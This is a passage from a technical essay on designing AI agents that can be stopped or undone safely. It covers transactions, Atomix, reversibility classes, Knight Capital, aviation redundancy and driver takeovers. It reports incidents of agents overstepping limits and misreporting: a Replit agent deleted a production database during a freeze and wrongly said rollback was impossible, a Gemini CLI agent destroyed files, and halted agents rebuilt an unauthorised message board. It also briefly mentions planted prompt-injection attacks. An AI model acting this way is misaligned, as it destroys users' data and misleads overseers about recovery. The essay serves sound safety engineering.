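If a company refuses or takes too long to reply, the coordinator tells the others to abort. In the normal case, *N* participants need 3*N* − 1 messages, or eight for the trip.

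A company can withdraw by itself until it has prepared, but after that it has to follow the coordinator's decision. If the coordinator fails when all three companies have prepared but none has heard the decision, they are "in doubt". The airline cannot confirm the seat, because the coordinator may have decided to abort, or release it, because the coordinator may have decided to commit. It has to keep the seat from other customers until someone repairs the coordinator.

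An in-doubt company, like the aircraft on the 2,000-metre runway, can neither proceed nor back out. Unlike the aircraft, it can wait, but nobody can buy the seat while it does.

Gray and Lamport's solution, Paxos Commit, uses 2*F* + 1 coordinators and keeps making progress as long as *F* + 1 of them work, so surviving one failure takes three coordinators. Extra coordinators cannot remove the problem entirely. Gray and Lamport cite a theorem that no deterministic procedure can guarantee both agreement and progress if messages can take any length of time and even one participant may fail.

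This method suits databases whose owners trust each other. An airline has little reason to let a stranger's AI agent coordinate its bookings, because an agent that crashed at the wrong moment would tie up seats indefinitely.

### Sagas and compensating actions

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed giving up the all-or-nothing rule for long database transactions, because these kept shorter transactions waiting for data. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, each of which takes effect immediately. If the whole sequence doesn't succeed, the database runs compensating actions to make up for the completed part. A compensating action, such as a refund, offsets an earlier action but doesn't erase it.

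If *T*<sub>1</sub> is the flight booking, *T*<sub>2</sub> the hotel booking, and *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are their cancellations, a trip that fails because no car is available becomes

$$T_1,\; T_2,\; C_2,\; C_1$$

The traveller has no trip and has lost $100. Meanwhile, the hotel may have turned away another guest because the room was taken.

A compensating action has to allow for changes other people have made since the original step. *The Saga Pattern* notes that programmers often find it easier to save the state before a step and restore it afterwards than to write a second step that reverses the first. Restoring the saved state is safe only if nobody else has changed the same record. For example, if a hotel has ten free rooms and the agent and another customer each book one, eight are left. Cancelling the agent's booking by restoring the saved figure of ten would erase the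 other customer's booking from the count, while adding one room back gives the correct figure of nine.

The agent can compensate by sending a second email to withdraw the first, but this doesn't fully offset the first email if the client has already read it and rearranged a week of meetings. An email that someone has read is an irreversible effect, a change that no available action can undo, so it makes sense for the agent to send the email last.

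Something must also survive the stop to run the compensating actions. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's proposal, the database management system provides the guarantee, so it doesn't depend on the program that requested the bookings. If an agent keeps its list of cancellations only in its own memory, ending its process erases the list and stops the clean-up.

### A fallback prepared in advance

Shavit and colleagues propose that users should always be able to start a graceful shutdown, a stop that first completes, reverses or hands over unfinished work. Their example is an agent that is arranging a meeting of five people and has sent only two invitations when someone turns it off. They suggest that agents always prepare a fallback before they act. Here, this could be a script, already running separately, that tells the two invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not take place.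 The script would also help if the agent crashed or lost its internet connection.

The order of the agent's steps affects what a stop leaves behind. If the agent sends a third invitation before adding that person to the script, a stop between the two steps leaves that invitee uninformed. If it updates the script first, the worst result is an apology to someone who never received an invitation. Model predictive shielding likewise has the backup manoeuvre ready before each step.

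The fallback for a meeting needs only a list of names, but the fallback for the travel agent requires a choice. If the agent stops after booking the flight and hotel, the fallback could be to cancel both for $100, keep them and alert the traveller, or book the car. The best choice may change if the hotel's free cancellation period ends or the client moves the visit. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that fallbacks become harder to maintain as tasks grow more complex, and that some may need an agent to carry them out, perhaps a separate one. That agent could also fail partway through.

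The white paper also suggests triggering shutdowns automatically when signs of risk pass a threshold, and compares this to stock market circuit breakers. An automatic shutdown, like a trading halt, can leave people with unfinished business, such as a half-booked trip, though the paper does not discuss this similarity.

### Changing an agent's task halfway

A user may interrupt an agent to change its task instead of ending it, and the agent must then continue from whatever state it has created. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this on 165 tasks across five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map service. The agents worked on an initial request until they had taken 60 per cent as many steps as in an uninterrupted run, then received a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition.

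The table gives the share of tasks each model completed when the message added a requirement. In the comparison runs, agents never received the message, but the researchers still judged them against the full task.

| Model | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
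| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% |

Agents that adapted successfully mostly did so within ten actions of the message. Of the 165 tasks given to each model, only one to five failed because of the interruption when they would otherwise have succeeded. But the comparison measures only how much the message helped, not how often the agents would have succeeded with the full request from the start, so some of the failures may be due to difficult tasks rather than the interruption.

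Leftovers from the old task can make an agent's answer wrong. In one case, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start at a place called Randyland. The agent did not fully replace the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so its answer described the wrong journey. A successful agent changed the field and recalculated the route.

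These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. None of the messages told an agent to stop, so the study does not measure how well an agent would clean up after itself.

### When the agent's own account is wrong

An agent that reverses its work has to know what it did. *Remediation* recounts two incidents from 2025 in which an agent got this wrong. In July, a coding agent from Replit deleted the database that Jason Lemkin's live service relied on, during a freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered his data.

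In the other case, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each move destroyed a file. When the user asked it to undo the moves, it looked for the files in the folder that had never been created.

The Replit agent said that an existing remedy would not work, while the Gemini agent tried to use one that did not exist. Both accounts are second-hand, and two cases cannot show how common such errors are. But they are a good reason to keep logs and backups outside the agent's control, as the essay recommends, because an agent asked to clean up after its own mistake may still hold the false belief that caused it.

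### When other agents have used the result

Stopping one agent is even less effective if others have already read its output. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested this in a smart home where one agent drew up a schedule for an assistant that answered questions and controlled a desk lamp. The researchers put an error in the schedule and raised the alarm 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. By then, 15 of 81 tasks had typically used the faulty data and the assistant had sent seven wrong commands to the lamp, with another 13 still to come.

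Blocking the faulty schedule at that point prevented none of the 13 actions, because the assistant had already copied the error into its memory. Blocking every command to every device prevented all of them but also disabled a separate agent that was working correctly. Cancelling calls in progress would have achieved little, because the first of the 13 typically came 7.6 seconds after the alarm. In seven other workflows the researchers tested, the agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions by the time the alarm came.

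Even stopping every agent may not be enough if new agents can repeat what they did. Zhan and colleagues report that in July 2026 OpenAI halted experiments whose agents had built an unauthorised message board, and that newly started agents built another within two days.

The researchers' system, Airlock, records which agent has read what and blocks only the actions that the bad data could affect. In the smart home, it stopped all 13 remaining lamp commands and left the healthy agent running, but seven earlier commands had already reached the lamp.

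## Can an AI agent be given a state that is safe to stop in?

Several systems from 2026 act earlier than Airlock by making an agent delay irreversible actions until the rest of its task has succeeded. Someone who stops the agent before then can still cancel its work, so the agent has something close to a backup set.

The order of the steps makes a large difference. Suppose the travel agent in the earlier example emailed the client first and then made its three bookings. The email would go out after 20 of the 88 seconds, so a stop at a random moment would come too late to prevent it 77 per cent of the time. If the agent instead sends the email after the companies have confirmed all the bookings, almost every stop comes before it. Stopping may still cost the traveller $100 for the flight, but that amount is known in advance.

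### How Atomix works

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that sits between agents and their tools and controls when an action becomes permanent. It groups actions into transactions, as a database does, but unlike two-phase commit, it works with ordinary email servers and booking sites that have no built-in support for it. Each tool needs an adapter, about 17 lines of code that describe what the tool changes and whether the change can be undone.

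1. **Recording.** When the agent calls a tool, the adapter records what the call reads, what it may change and what kind of effect it has.
2. **Acting or waiting.** Atomix carries out the call at once or holds it back, depending on the kind of effect.
3. **Sealing.** Once every call has finished or been cancelled, the orchestrator (the program that runs the agents) seals the transaction. Any later addition makes Atomix abort it.
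4. **Checking.** Atomix waits until all earlier work on the same resources has finished, and then checks that nothing the agent read has changed in the meantime.
5. **Committing or aborting.** Atomix makes everything permanent, or cancels what it can and discards the rest.

| Kind of effect | Example | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | The tool acts at once | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels it |
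| Bufferable | Change to a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email | Atomix holds the call and tells the agent that it is queued | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

The check in step 4 follows an exact rule. Atomix numbers all reads and effects in order. Let *e*(*T*) be the highest number in transaction *T*, and let *R*(*T*) be the set of resources that the transaction reads or may change. Each resource *r* has a marker *F*(*r*), which the orchestrator raises to a given number only when every transaction on that resource with a lower number has finished. The transaction may commit when

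$$F(r) \ge e(T) \text{ for every } r \in R(T)$$

Suppose one agent is cancelling a hotel reservation in transaction 5 while another is changing the reservation's dates in transaction 8. The date change has to wait until the cancellation commits or aborts. If the cancellation commits, the second agent's information about the reservation is out of date, so Atomix aborts the date change and lets that agent try again.

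In the booking example, the agent reserves the flight, hotel and car and receives real confirmations, but the email to the client is not sent yet. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the unsent email. A person who stops the agent can use the same procedure, but only if Atomix keeps running.

### How well it worked

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on customer-service tasks for an online shop, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the agent. They gave each tool call a 30 per cent chance of a fault, such as a lost reply after the tool had acted. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or unfinished changes. In a separate test, a workflow prepared an email and then had to abort, for example because of a timeout or outdated information.

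| Method | Clean successes with 30% faults | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 53% | 200 |
| Sagas | 7% | 400 |
| Try–confirm–cancel | 3% | 0 |
| Locks, log and rollback | 3% | 0 |
| No protection | 0% | 500 |

Checkpoint replay saves the agent's own state and repeats the work from there after a fault. It succeeded on 16 of 30 tasks, nearly as many as Atomix, which succeeded on 17. But repeating the work also repeats the agent's calls, so checkpoint replay sent 200 emails that should not have gone out. Sagas sent 400 because a compensating action cannot unsend an email.

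Atomix sent none of the invalid emails and, in a matching test, delivered all 500 valid ones. Two older methods did equally well but needed more code for the email tool. Try–confirm–cancel, in which each tool makes a provisional change and later confirms or cancels it, needed about 50 lines, and the method with locks and a log needed about 30. Holding back irreversible actions therefore works in more than one design, and Atomix's main advantage is that it takes less work to set up.

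The wide gap in clean successes is partly due to the test. With the same fault rate on WebArena, a set of website tasks, the method with locks and a log reached 48 per cent and Atomix 57 per cent. On OSWorld, which tests agents on a desktop computer, the figures were 32 and 37 per cent. When faults on the shop tasks came in bursts, at an overall rate of about 12 per cent, agents with no protection succeeded 60 per cent of the time and those using Atomix 67 per cent. The researchers also wrote their own versions of the competing methods, so the results are not a ranking of finished products.

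### What the guarantee depends on

Atomix protects against a premature email only if every action passes through an adapter, the adapters describe the tools correctly, and the orchestrator never reports earlier work as finished before it is. An agent that can run any command on a computer could break the first condition by sending an email without the email tool.

Correct labels matter most, because Atomix enforces the adapter's labels even when they are wrong. When the researchers mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out.

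| Error in the adapter | Result |
|---|---|
| Lists more resources than the tool affects | No harm, but agents wait for each other more often |
| Lists too few resources | 66 conflicting changes |
| Gives the wrong kind of effect | 17 irreversible actions got through |
| Has no way of cancelling an action | 35 effects remained, with an alert |

If a tool's label is wrong about how hard its actions are to undo, the error is safe only when the label overstates the difficulty. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent system that reduces the room for error by deriving each tool's label from its permissions. A programmer can declare a tool's actions harder to undo than its permissions imply, but the system won't start if any tool's actions are declared easier to undo. Somebody still has to classify the permissions correctly, but a system has far fewer kinds of permission than tools.

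Even with correct labels, Atomix does not check whether an action is sensible, so it could still let an email go to the wrong client. In 22 trials with invalid requests, it committed all 22, and it rejected them only after the researchers added a separate check.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines holding actions back with such a check. The system makes local changes in a separate copy and keeps outgoing actions in an outbox until it has examined the task as a whole. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a computer failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the summary may reveal the key. The system tracks which results came from which sources, so it can block the message before anyone receives it.

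Cordon caught the violation before it took effect in all 45 risky workflows the researchers tried, while methods based on existing defences caught it in 14. The researchers chose workflows in which the danger came from a combination of steps, which Cordon was built to detect, so the comparison favours it. Undoing local changes took about 4 milliseconds, so an agent inside such a system can stop quickly and cleanly as long as nothing has left the outbox.

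### Five levels of reversibility

Programmers can label tools consistently only if they agree on the labels. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five levels, called Reversibility Classes, and a default rule for each.

| Level | What recovery takes | May the agent act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Yes |
| R1 | Restoring the exact earlier state | Yes, but it must report the action |
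| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost | Only within a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | No, it must ask each time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never |

Booking a flight with a $100 cancellation fee would be R2, and emailing a client would be R4. An action qualifies as R1 only if someone has recorded the whole earlier state, the agent already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An unclassified tool counts as R4 unless a trusted description justifies a lower level.

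The same tool can belong to different levels depending on how an agent uses it. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab, unsaved text in a simple text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. A label such as "closes a tab" is therefore not enough to tell whether stopping afterwards is safe.

The researchers drafted labels for 536 tools from 20 software servers. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 in R4, the least reversible class. R4 therefore contains more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. These counts describe what the tools can do, not how often agents use them.

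The labels are uncertain. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Most of the ratings were AI suggestions that he approved in batches, so the review cannot show which set is right. Many disagreements were about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it. This is a serious problem for Atomix, which assumes correct labels for every tool, because two careful attempts at labelling can differ on half the tools.

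### Undoing work after a failure

Another approach is to let the agent act immediately and repair the damage if something goes wrong. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds a log and a recovery program to an existing agent. After a fault, the program repeats the call if the problem looks temporary, then uses a language model to find an alternative tool, and finally runs compensating actions in reverse order. It looks for these actions in the programmer's settings or the tool's description, and otherwise uses the language model to find them.

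In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed and the first two needed cancelling. RAC cleaned up fully in two of three runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An ordinary agent never did, even with detailed instructions. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to explain the difference, but a stronger model evidently doesn't guarantee better recovery.

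Another risk is that RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it finds no compensating action for it. That is correct for a command that prints text on a screen but wrong for one that sends an email. Reversibility Classes make the opposite assumption about unknown tools, which is safer but leads to more interruptions. RAC also always rolls back the whole task, so if a car booking failed, the traveller would lose a good flight too.

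An agent can return to an earlier state more easily if its whole environment can be restored too. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the state of both the agent and its environment before every action. When the agent gets stuck, the system returns both to an earlier point but keeps notes on what went wrong. This raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. The method suits a simulation or a private copy of some files, but an airline would not reset its booking system because a customer's agent had made a mistake.

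Even a private file may not stay private for long. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then tried different ways of undoing the agent's edit.

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the old file | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
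| Remove only the agent's changes | Works, and keeps the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone |

All four files tested gave the same results. The restored file matched the original exactly, so a simple test would have reported a successful recovery even though the colleague's work was lost.

In Git, the standard system for tracking versions of software, the usual undo command removed the wrong changes when a colleague had saved work after the agent. It took the colleague's changes out of the project's history and left the agent's in place. Checking first that nobody had added anything since the agent's changes prevented this, but the undo then had to wait for a person.

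### Knight Capital and the return to an old version

An old version can itself be dangerous. Knight Capital, a US broker, went back to one on 1 August 2012 in its order router, a program that automatically split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by its regulator, the SEC, describes what happened.

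The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting code elsewhere and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, the firm installed new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

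When the market opened on 1 August, orders with this setting reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but on the eighth the orders switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges because its check for when to stop no longer worked.

Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. These servers then ran the old version, and incoming orders activated Power Peg on them as well. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion it did not have. It lost more than $460 million, and according to the SEC (2013) it later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

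The old version had caused no such trouble in earlier years because nothing switched Power Peg on. By 1 August, customers' orders were arriving with the setting that switched it on. Removing the new code brought back the old software, but orders still carried that setting, so the router returned to a state that was no longer safe. The same could happen to an AI agent that restores last month's version of a program after other programs have changed to work with the new one.

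Disconnecting the router from the market would have been far better than an untested return to earlier software. Knight would still have had to deal with the unwanted shares, but their number would have stopped growing. The SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The account in which the shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control stopped trading when the account exceeded it.

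### Information and other people's reactions

None of these systems can undo certain effects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a local file does not withdraw a published release, and that cancelling a call does not delete data that someone has copied. Reversibility Classes therefore put any intended disclosure to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message, and a company may not lower that rating.

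An agent can also disclose information while it appears only to be reading. If it has seen a customer's address and then requests a web page whose link includes that address, the website's owner can record it. Holding back emails would not prevent this. Waghmare and Sufi use a guard that, once the agent has read data, treats any call that can send data out as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list.

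People may also react to a formally reversible action before the agent reverses it. Atomix makes reservations immediately because the agent needs real confirmations, so the hotel may turn away another guest before Atomix cancels, just as with a saga. Holding back the reservation as well would avoid this, but the agent would not know whether it could have the room, and someone else might take it. Mohammadi and colleagues accept that others may see a reservation before it is final, because this lets Atomix work with companies that have not changed their systems.

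### Steps that cannot wait

Some tasks need an irreversible step near the beginning. If the travel agent has to ask the client which day is convenient, it must send that email before booking anything. Atomix would only queue the email, so the client could not answer it. The programmer would have to split the task into two transactions, one for the question and one for the bookings. Stopping the agent between them would leave the client waiting for news, so that point would need its own fallback.

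Two irreversible steps at the end cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent has to email the client and pay a nonrefundable deposit. Atomix releases these actions one after the other. If the email goes out and the payment then keeps failing, Atomix can only record what happened and stop. It cannot make both happen together unless the email server and the bank cooperate, as in two-phase commit.

A stricter system could refuse irreversible steps altogether. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests one that looks for a way to undo each action and blocks the action if it finds none that is good enough. A sequence of undo steps gets the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible effect is enough to block an action. With six language models on three types of customer service, the average task-completion score rose in only eight of 18 combinations. Four weaker models scored 0.11 to 0.18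 points higher on airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. But on shop tasks, the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

The score does not measure how much harm the system prevented, so the loss may sometimes be worth it. But it shows that many useful tasks include a step that cannot be satisfactorily undone. *MemTX* (2026) is less drastic and lets an agent take an irreversible action once it has settled the belief behind it. For example, a refund stays blocked while the customer's eligibility is still a provisional entry in the agent's memory. The agent can therefore take irreversible steps early in a task, but stopping it after the refund does not reverse the refund.

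Delay also causes problems. A warning about a fraudulent payment is of little use if it is held until a long task finishes. In Atomix, an agent that hangs can also hold up every later transaction on the same resource until the orchestrator abandons it. When the researchers kept the markers from advancing at all, nothing unsafe happened, but all 200 transactions in the test waited and none finished.

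The longer an action waits, the more likely the facts behind it are to have changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has found a set of data ready for release. Before the release, someone may add a harmless note to the data's record, or the data may fail a new test. Both events change the record's version number, so a system that checks only that number, as Atomix does, will abort in both cases. The agent loses time when it aborts over a harmless note, and if the resource changes often, it may have to start again repeatedly.

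### How often a person has to approve

If an agent can neither undo an action nor put it off, the remaining safeguard is to ask a person first. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends requiring stronger evidence and more independent review for actions that are harder to repair. This would be practical if such actions were rare.

Waghmare and Sufi checked how often their rules would have interrupted 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. In some runs, attackers had planted instructions in material the agent read. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action.

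| Rule for asking | Harmful actions caught, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only before severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with the guard against disclosure | 29 | 1,904 |

The researchers had hoped finer labels would reduce the number of requests, but that number rose by nine. The 11 extra attacks were caught only because the researchers treated web requests as a possible way to leak data. When they treated web requests as ordinary reading, the number of attacks caught fell back to 18. The result is stronger evidence for watching for disclosure than for having five levels.

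Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent completed its task, 651 would have paused at least once. At this rate, a company with 10,000 runs a day would receive about 15,700 requests a day. Answering them would take 87 hours of work a day at 20 seconds each, which is not long to decide whether an action is safe. The replay could not show how people would have answered, or what the agents would have done after a refusal.

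## If stopping is unsafe, what can take over?

Asking a person for approval can keep an AI agent out of trouble, but it comes too late if the agent is already in trouble or an aircraft's flight computer has failed in mid-air. A system that cannot stop safely needs something else to keep it under control. Engineers can install spare equipment, or design the system to hand control to a person or a second controller.

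| Substitute for stopping | What it relies on | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant equipment | Faults that affect one channel at a time | One cause disables several channels |
| A person | Enough time, attention and skill | The person acts too late or misjudges the situation |
| A second controller | A timely switch and a backup that can cope | The switch comes too late, or the backup fails too |

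### Redundancy and voting

A redundant system has several channels that can each do the same job. Suppose two computers calculate the angle of an aircraft's elevator, the surface at the tail that raises or lowers the nose. If one gives 4 degrees and the other 19, at least one is wrong, but comparing them does not show which. If a third computer gives 4.1, the system can use the median, 4.1 degrees, and the aircraft can keep flying. An average would be less safe, because the faulty result would raise it to about 9 degrees.

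The Boeing 777's main flight computers choose the median in this way, according to Siewiorek and Narasimhan. Airbus instead uses pairs of computers, in which one issues commands and the other checks them. If their results differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the pair disconnects and a standby pair takes over, so the system doesn't have to identify which computer was wrong.

Let *p* be the probability that one channel fails during a flight. If the channels fail independently, a system that needs two working channels out of three fails with probability

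$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, *P* is about 3 in a million, so the system fails about 330 times less often than a single channel. A pair that disconnects whenever either computer fails disconnects on about 2 flights in 1,000, twice as often as a single computer fails. But with the pair, a wrong order gets through only if both computers go wrong in the same way.

Now suppose that a share *β* of each channel's failures has a common cause, such as a power surge, that disables all three channels at once. The probability becomes approximately

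$$P \approx \beta p + 3\left((1-\beta)p\right)^2$$

If *β* is 5 per cent, an invented figure, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is 2.7 in a million. The system now fails almost 18 times as often as before. A fourth channel would hardly help, because it would not change the first term.

Boeing's requirements for the 777's three data buses, which carry messages between the computers, allow for the possibility that a single cause disables more than one bus. The limit for losing one bus is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. If the buses failed independently at that rate, the chance of losing all three would be 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, but Boeing's limit is 1 in 10<sup>11</sup>, which is 10,000 times higher.

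Computers running identical software can fail together. If a program mishandles a rare combination of speed and height, all three copies make the same mistake at once, and voting doesn't catch it. Airbus therefore adds a second group of computers with a different processor, and separate teams write the software with different tools. Sensors of the same type can also fail together, as the speed probes on Air France 447 did in ice.

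Boeing used different processors too, but wrote the 777's flight software only once and translated it into machine code with three different compilers. Researchers had shown that separate teams can all inherit a mistake in the requirements, so Boeing concentrated on getting the requirements right.

Even a small difference between channels can help. The Huygens probe, which landed on Saturn's moon Titan in 2005, had two computers that each ran the whole mission. One sent its data six seconds after the other, so a brief break in the radio link would not block the same data from both.

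Redundancy is especially useful when a system can neither stop nor wait for help. A spacecraft entering orbit around a planet must manoeuvre at the right time, so switching to its "safe" mode could ruin the mission. Siewiorek and Narasimhan report that engineers effectively disabled this response during such phases. On the Jupiter orbiter Galileo, both halves of the command system could work on the same critical task in parallel.

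Extra copies give much less protection when the component is a neural network, because every copy misreads the same image in the same way. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that learned components often share design faults, and gives this as a reason to combine different algorithms or types of sensor.

### How well drivers take over

A person differs from a computer about as much as a backup can, but may need several seconds to take control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) has the largest recent set of measurements, covering 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars had Level 2 assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road.

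In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of the cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

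For example, a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second is 4 seconds from a collision. If the brakes take effect 1.2 seconds later, the gap has shrunk to 14 metres and the time to collision is 2.8 seconds. That time then starts to rise only if the driver brakes at more than about 1.8 metres per second squared.

The takeovers did not necessarily make the conflicts more dangerous. Drivers usually intervene because a danger is growing, and the margin might have shrunk further without them. An estimated three quarters of these conflicts were over within five seconds. But the drivers were already supposed to be watching the road, and in 65.6 per cent of takeovers that involved braking or steering, they acted before the assistance switched off.

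At Level 3 automation, drivers may do something else until the car asks them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how long this takes. It defines takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature found an average of 2.72 seconds, with means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

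The slowest drivers matter more for safety than the average one. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds but almost 600 metres in 19.79 seconds. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment without urgent danger in which takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The slowest of those drivers would not have taken over within the 10 seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 allows before a car starts to stop by itself.

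Researchers often give drivers 7 seconds to take over, which Liang and colleagues consider too short for many situations. The studies they compare recommend 5 to 15 seconds, on average about 6 seconds more than the typical driver in those studies needed. But more warning time does not always help, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

Some cars give far less warning. In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars signaled the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. Few drivers who relied on the signal could have responded in time.

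*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) points out that a driver can react quickly and still carry out a badly coordinated manoeuvre. Knowing what is happening on the road does not guarantee a good takeover either. The driver's spare mental capacity matters more, according to studies reviewed in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025).

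Car designers can plan for a driver who never responds. In the simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, participants who might have been asleep had 30 seconds to take over, and the car stopped if they did not. The car therefore did not rely on the person as the final safeguard, whereas an aircraft would rely on its pilot.

### Taking over from an AI agent

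People who supervise AI agents also lose track of what is going on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users who rarely have to intervene in a system gradually lose the ability to do it well. Programmers who let an agent write their code, for instance, become so unfamiliar with it that they struggle to find even simple mistakes.

A person who takes over mid-task also needs to know what the agent has already started. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) notes that the system must have a rule for actions in progress, such as aborting at once or finishing the current step.

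Knowing when to step in is also hard, because agents correct many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8 per cent) and 66 of 201 errors in web tasks (32.8 per cent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered more often than the older Claude 3.7, so current models may do better. A supervisor who stepped in after every error would often interrupt an agent that was about to fix its own mistake. Waiting is sensible if the agent has mistyped a search term, but not if its next step is to send money.

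### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture replaces the human with a second program. It pairs a complex main controller, which nobody has fully verified, with a simple verified one. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the machine is about to leave the states from which that controller can keep it safe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed this design so they could test new controllers and update software on safety-critical systems.

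Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of backup. A recovery controller gets the machine out of danger and then returns control, as Auto GCAS does. A reversionary controller finishes the task itself, usually less well than the main controller would have. For example, a basic autopilot could take over from a faulty neural network and fly the aircraft to its destination.

A recovery controller needs a rule for when to hand back control. If it does so as soon as the machine is safe, the main controller may steer straight back towards the danger, and repeated switching can wear out the machinery. Designers can prevent this by keeping the recovery controller active until a separate condition is met, such as a clear path ahead.

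The monitor needs information about which states the backup can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on safe switching. The monitor will switch too late if designers overestimate what the backup can do, and will interrupt the main controller unnecessarily if they underestimate it.

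An aircraft may also face two dangers at once, such as hitting the ground and entering forbidden airspace. If each danger has its own backup, the monitor must select one. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that handles the more critical danger first, so it might avoid the ground by climbing into the forbidden airspace. A single backup could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more and take longer to develop.

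### A guardrail that steers an AI agent to safety

Many AI agents have a guardrail, a program that checks their actions and blocks dangerous ones. Blocking an action does not help when the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a guardrail, ReGuard, that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. ReGuard is a version of Meta's Llama 3.2, a small language model with about a billion parameters.

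ReGuard learns from what happens after an action, such as a collision, instead of from labels that mark text as safe or unsafe. A margin ℓ(*s*) measures how far state *s* is from failure, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. During training, ReGuard learns to estimate

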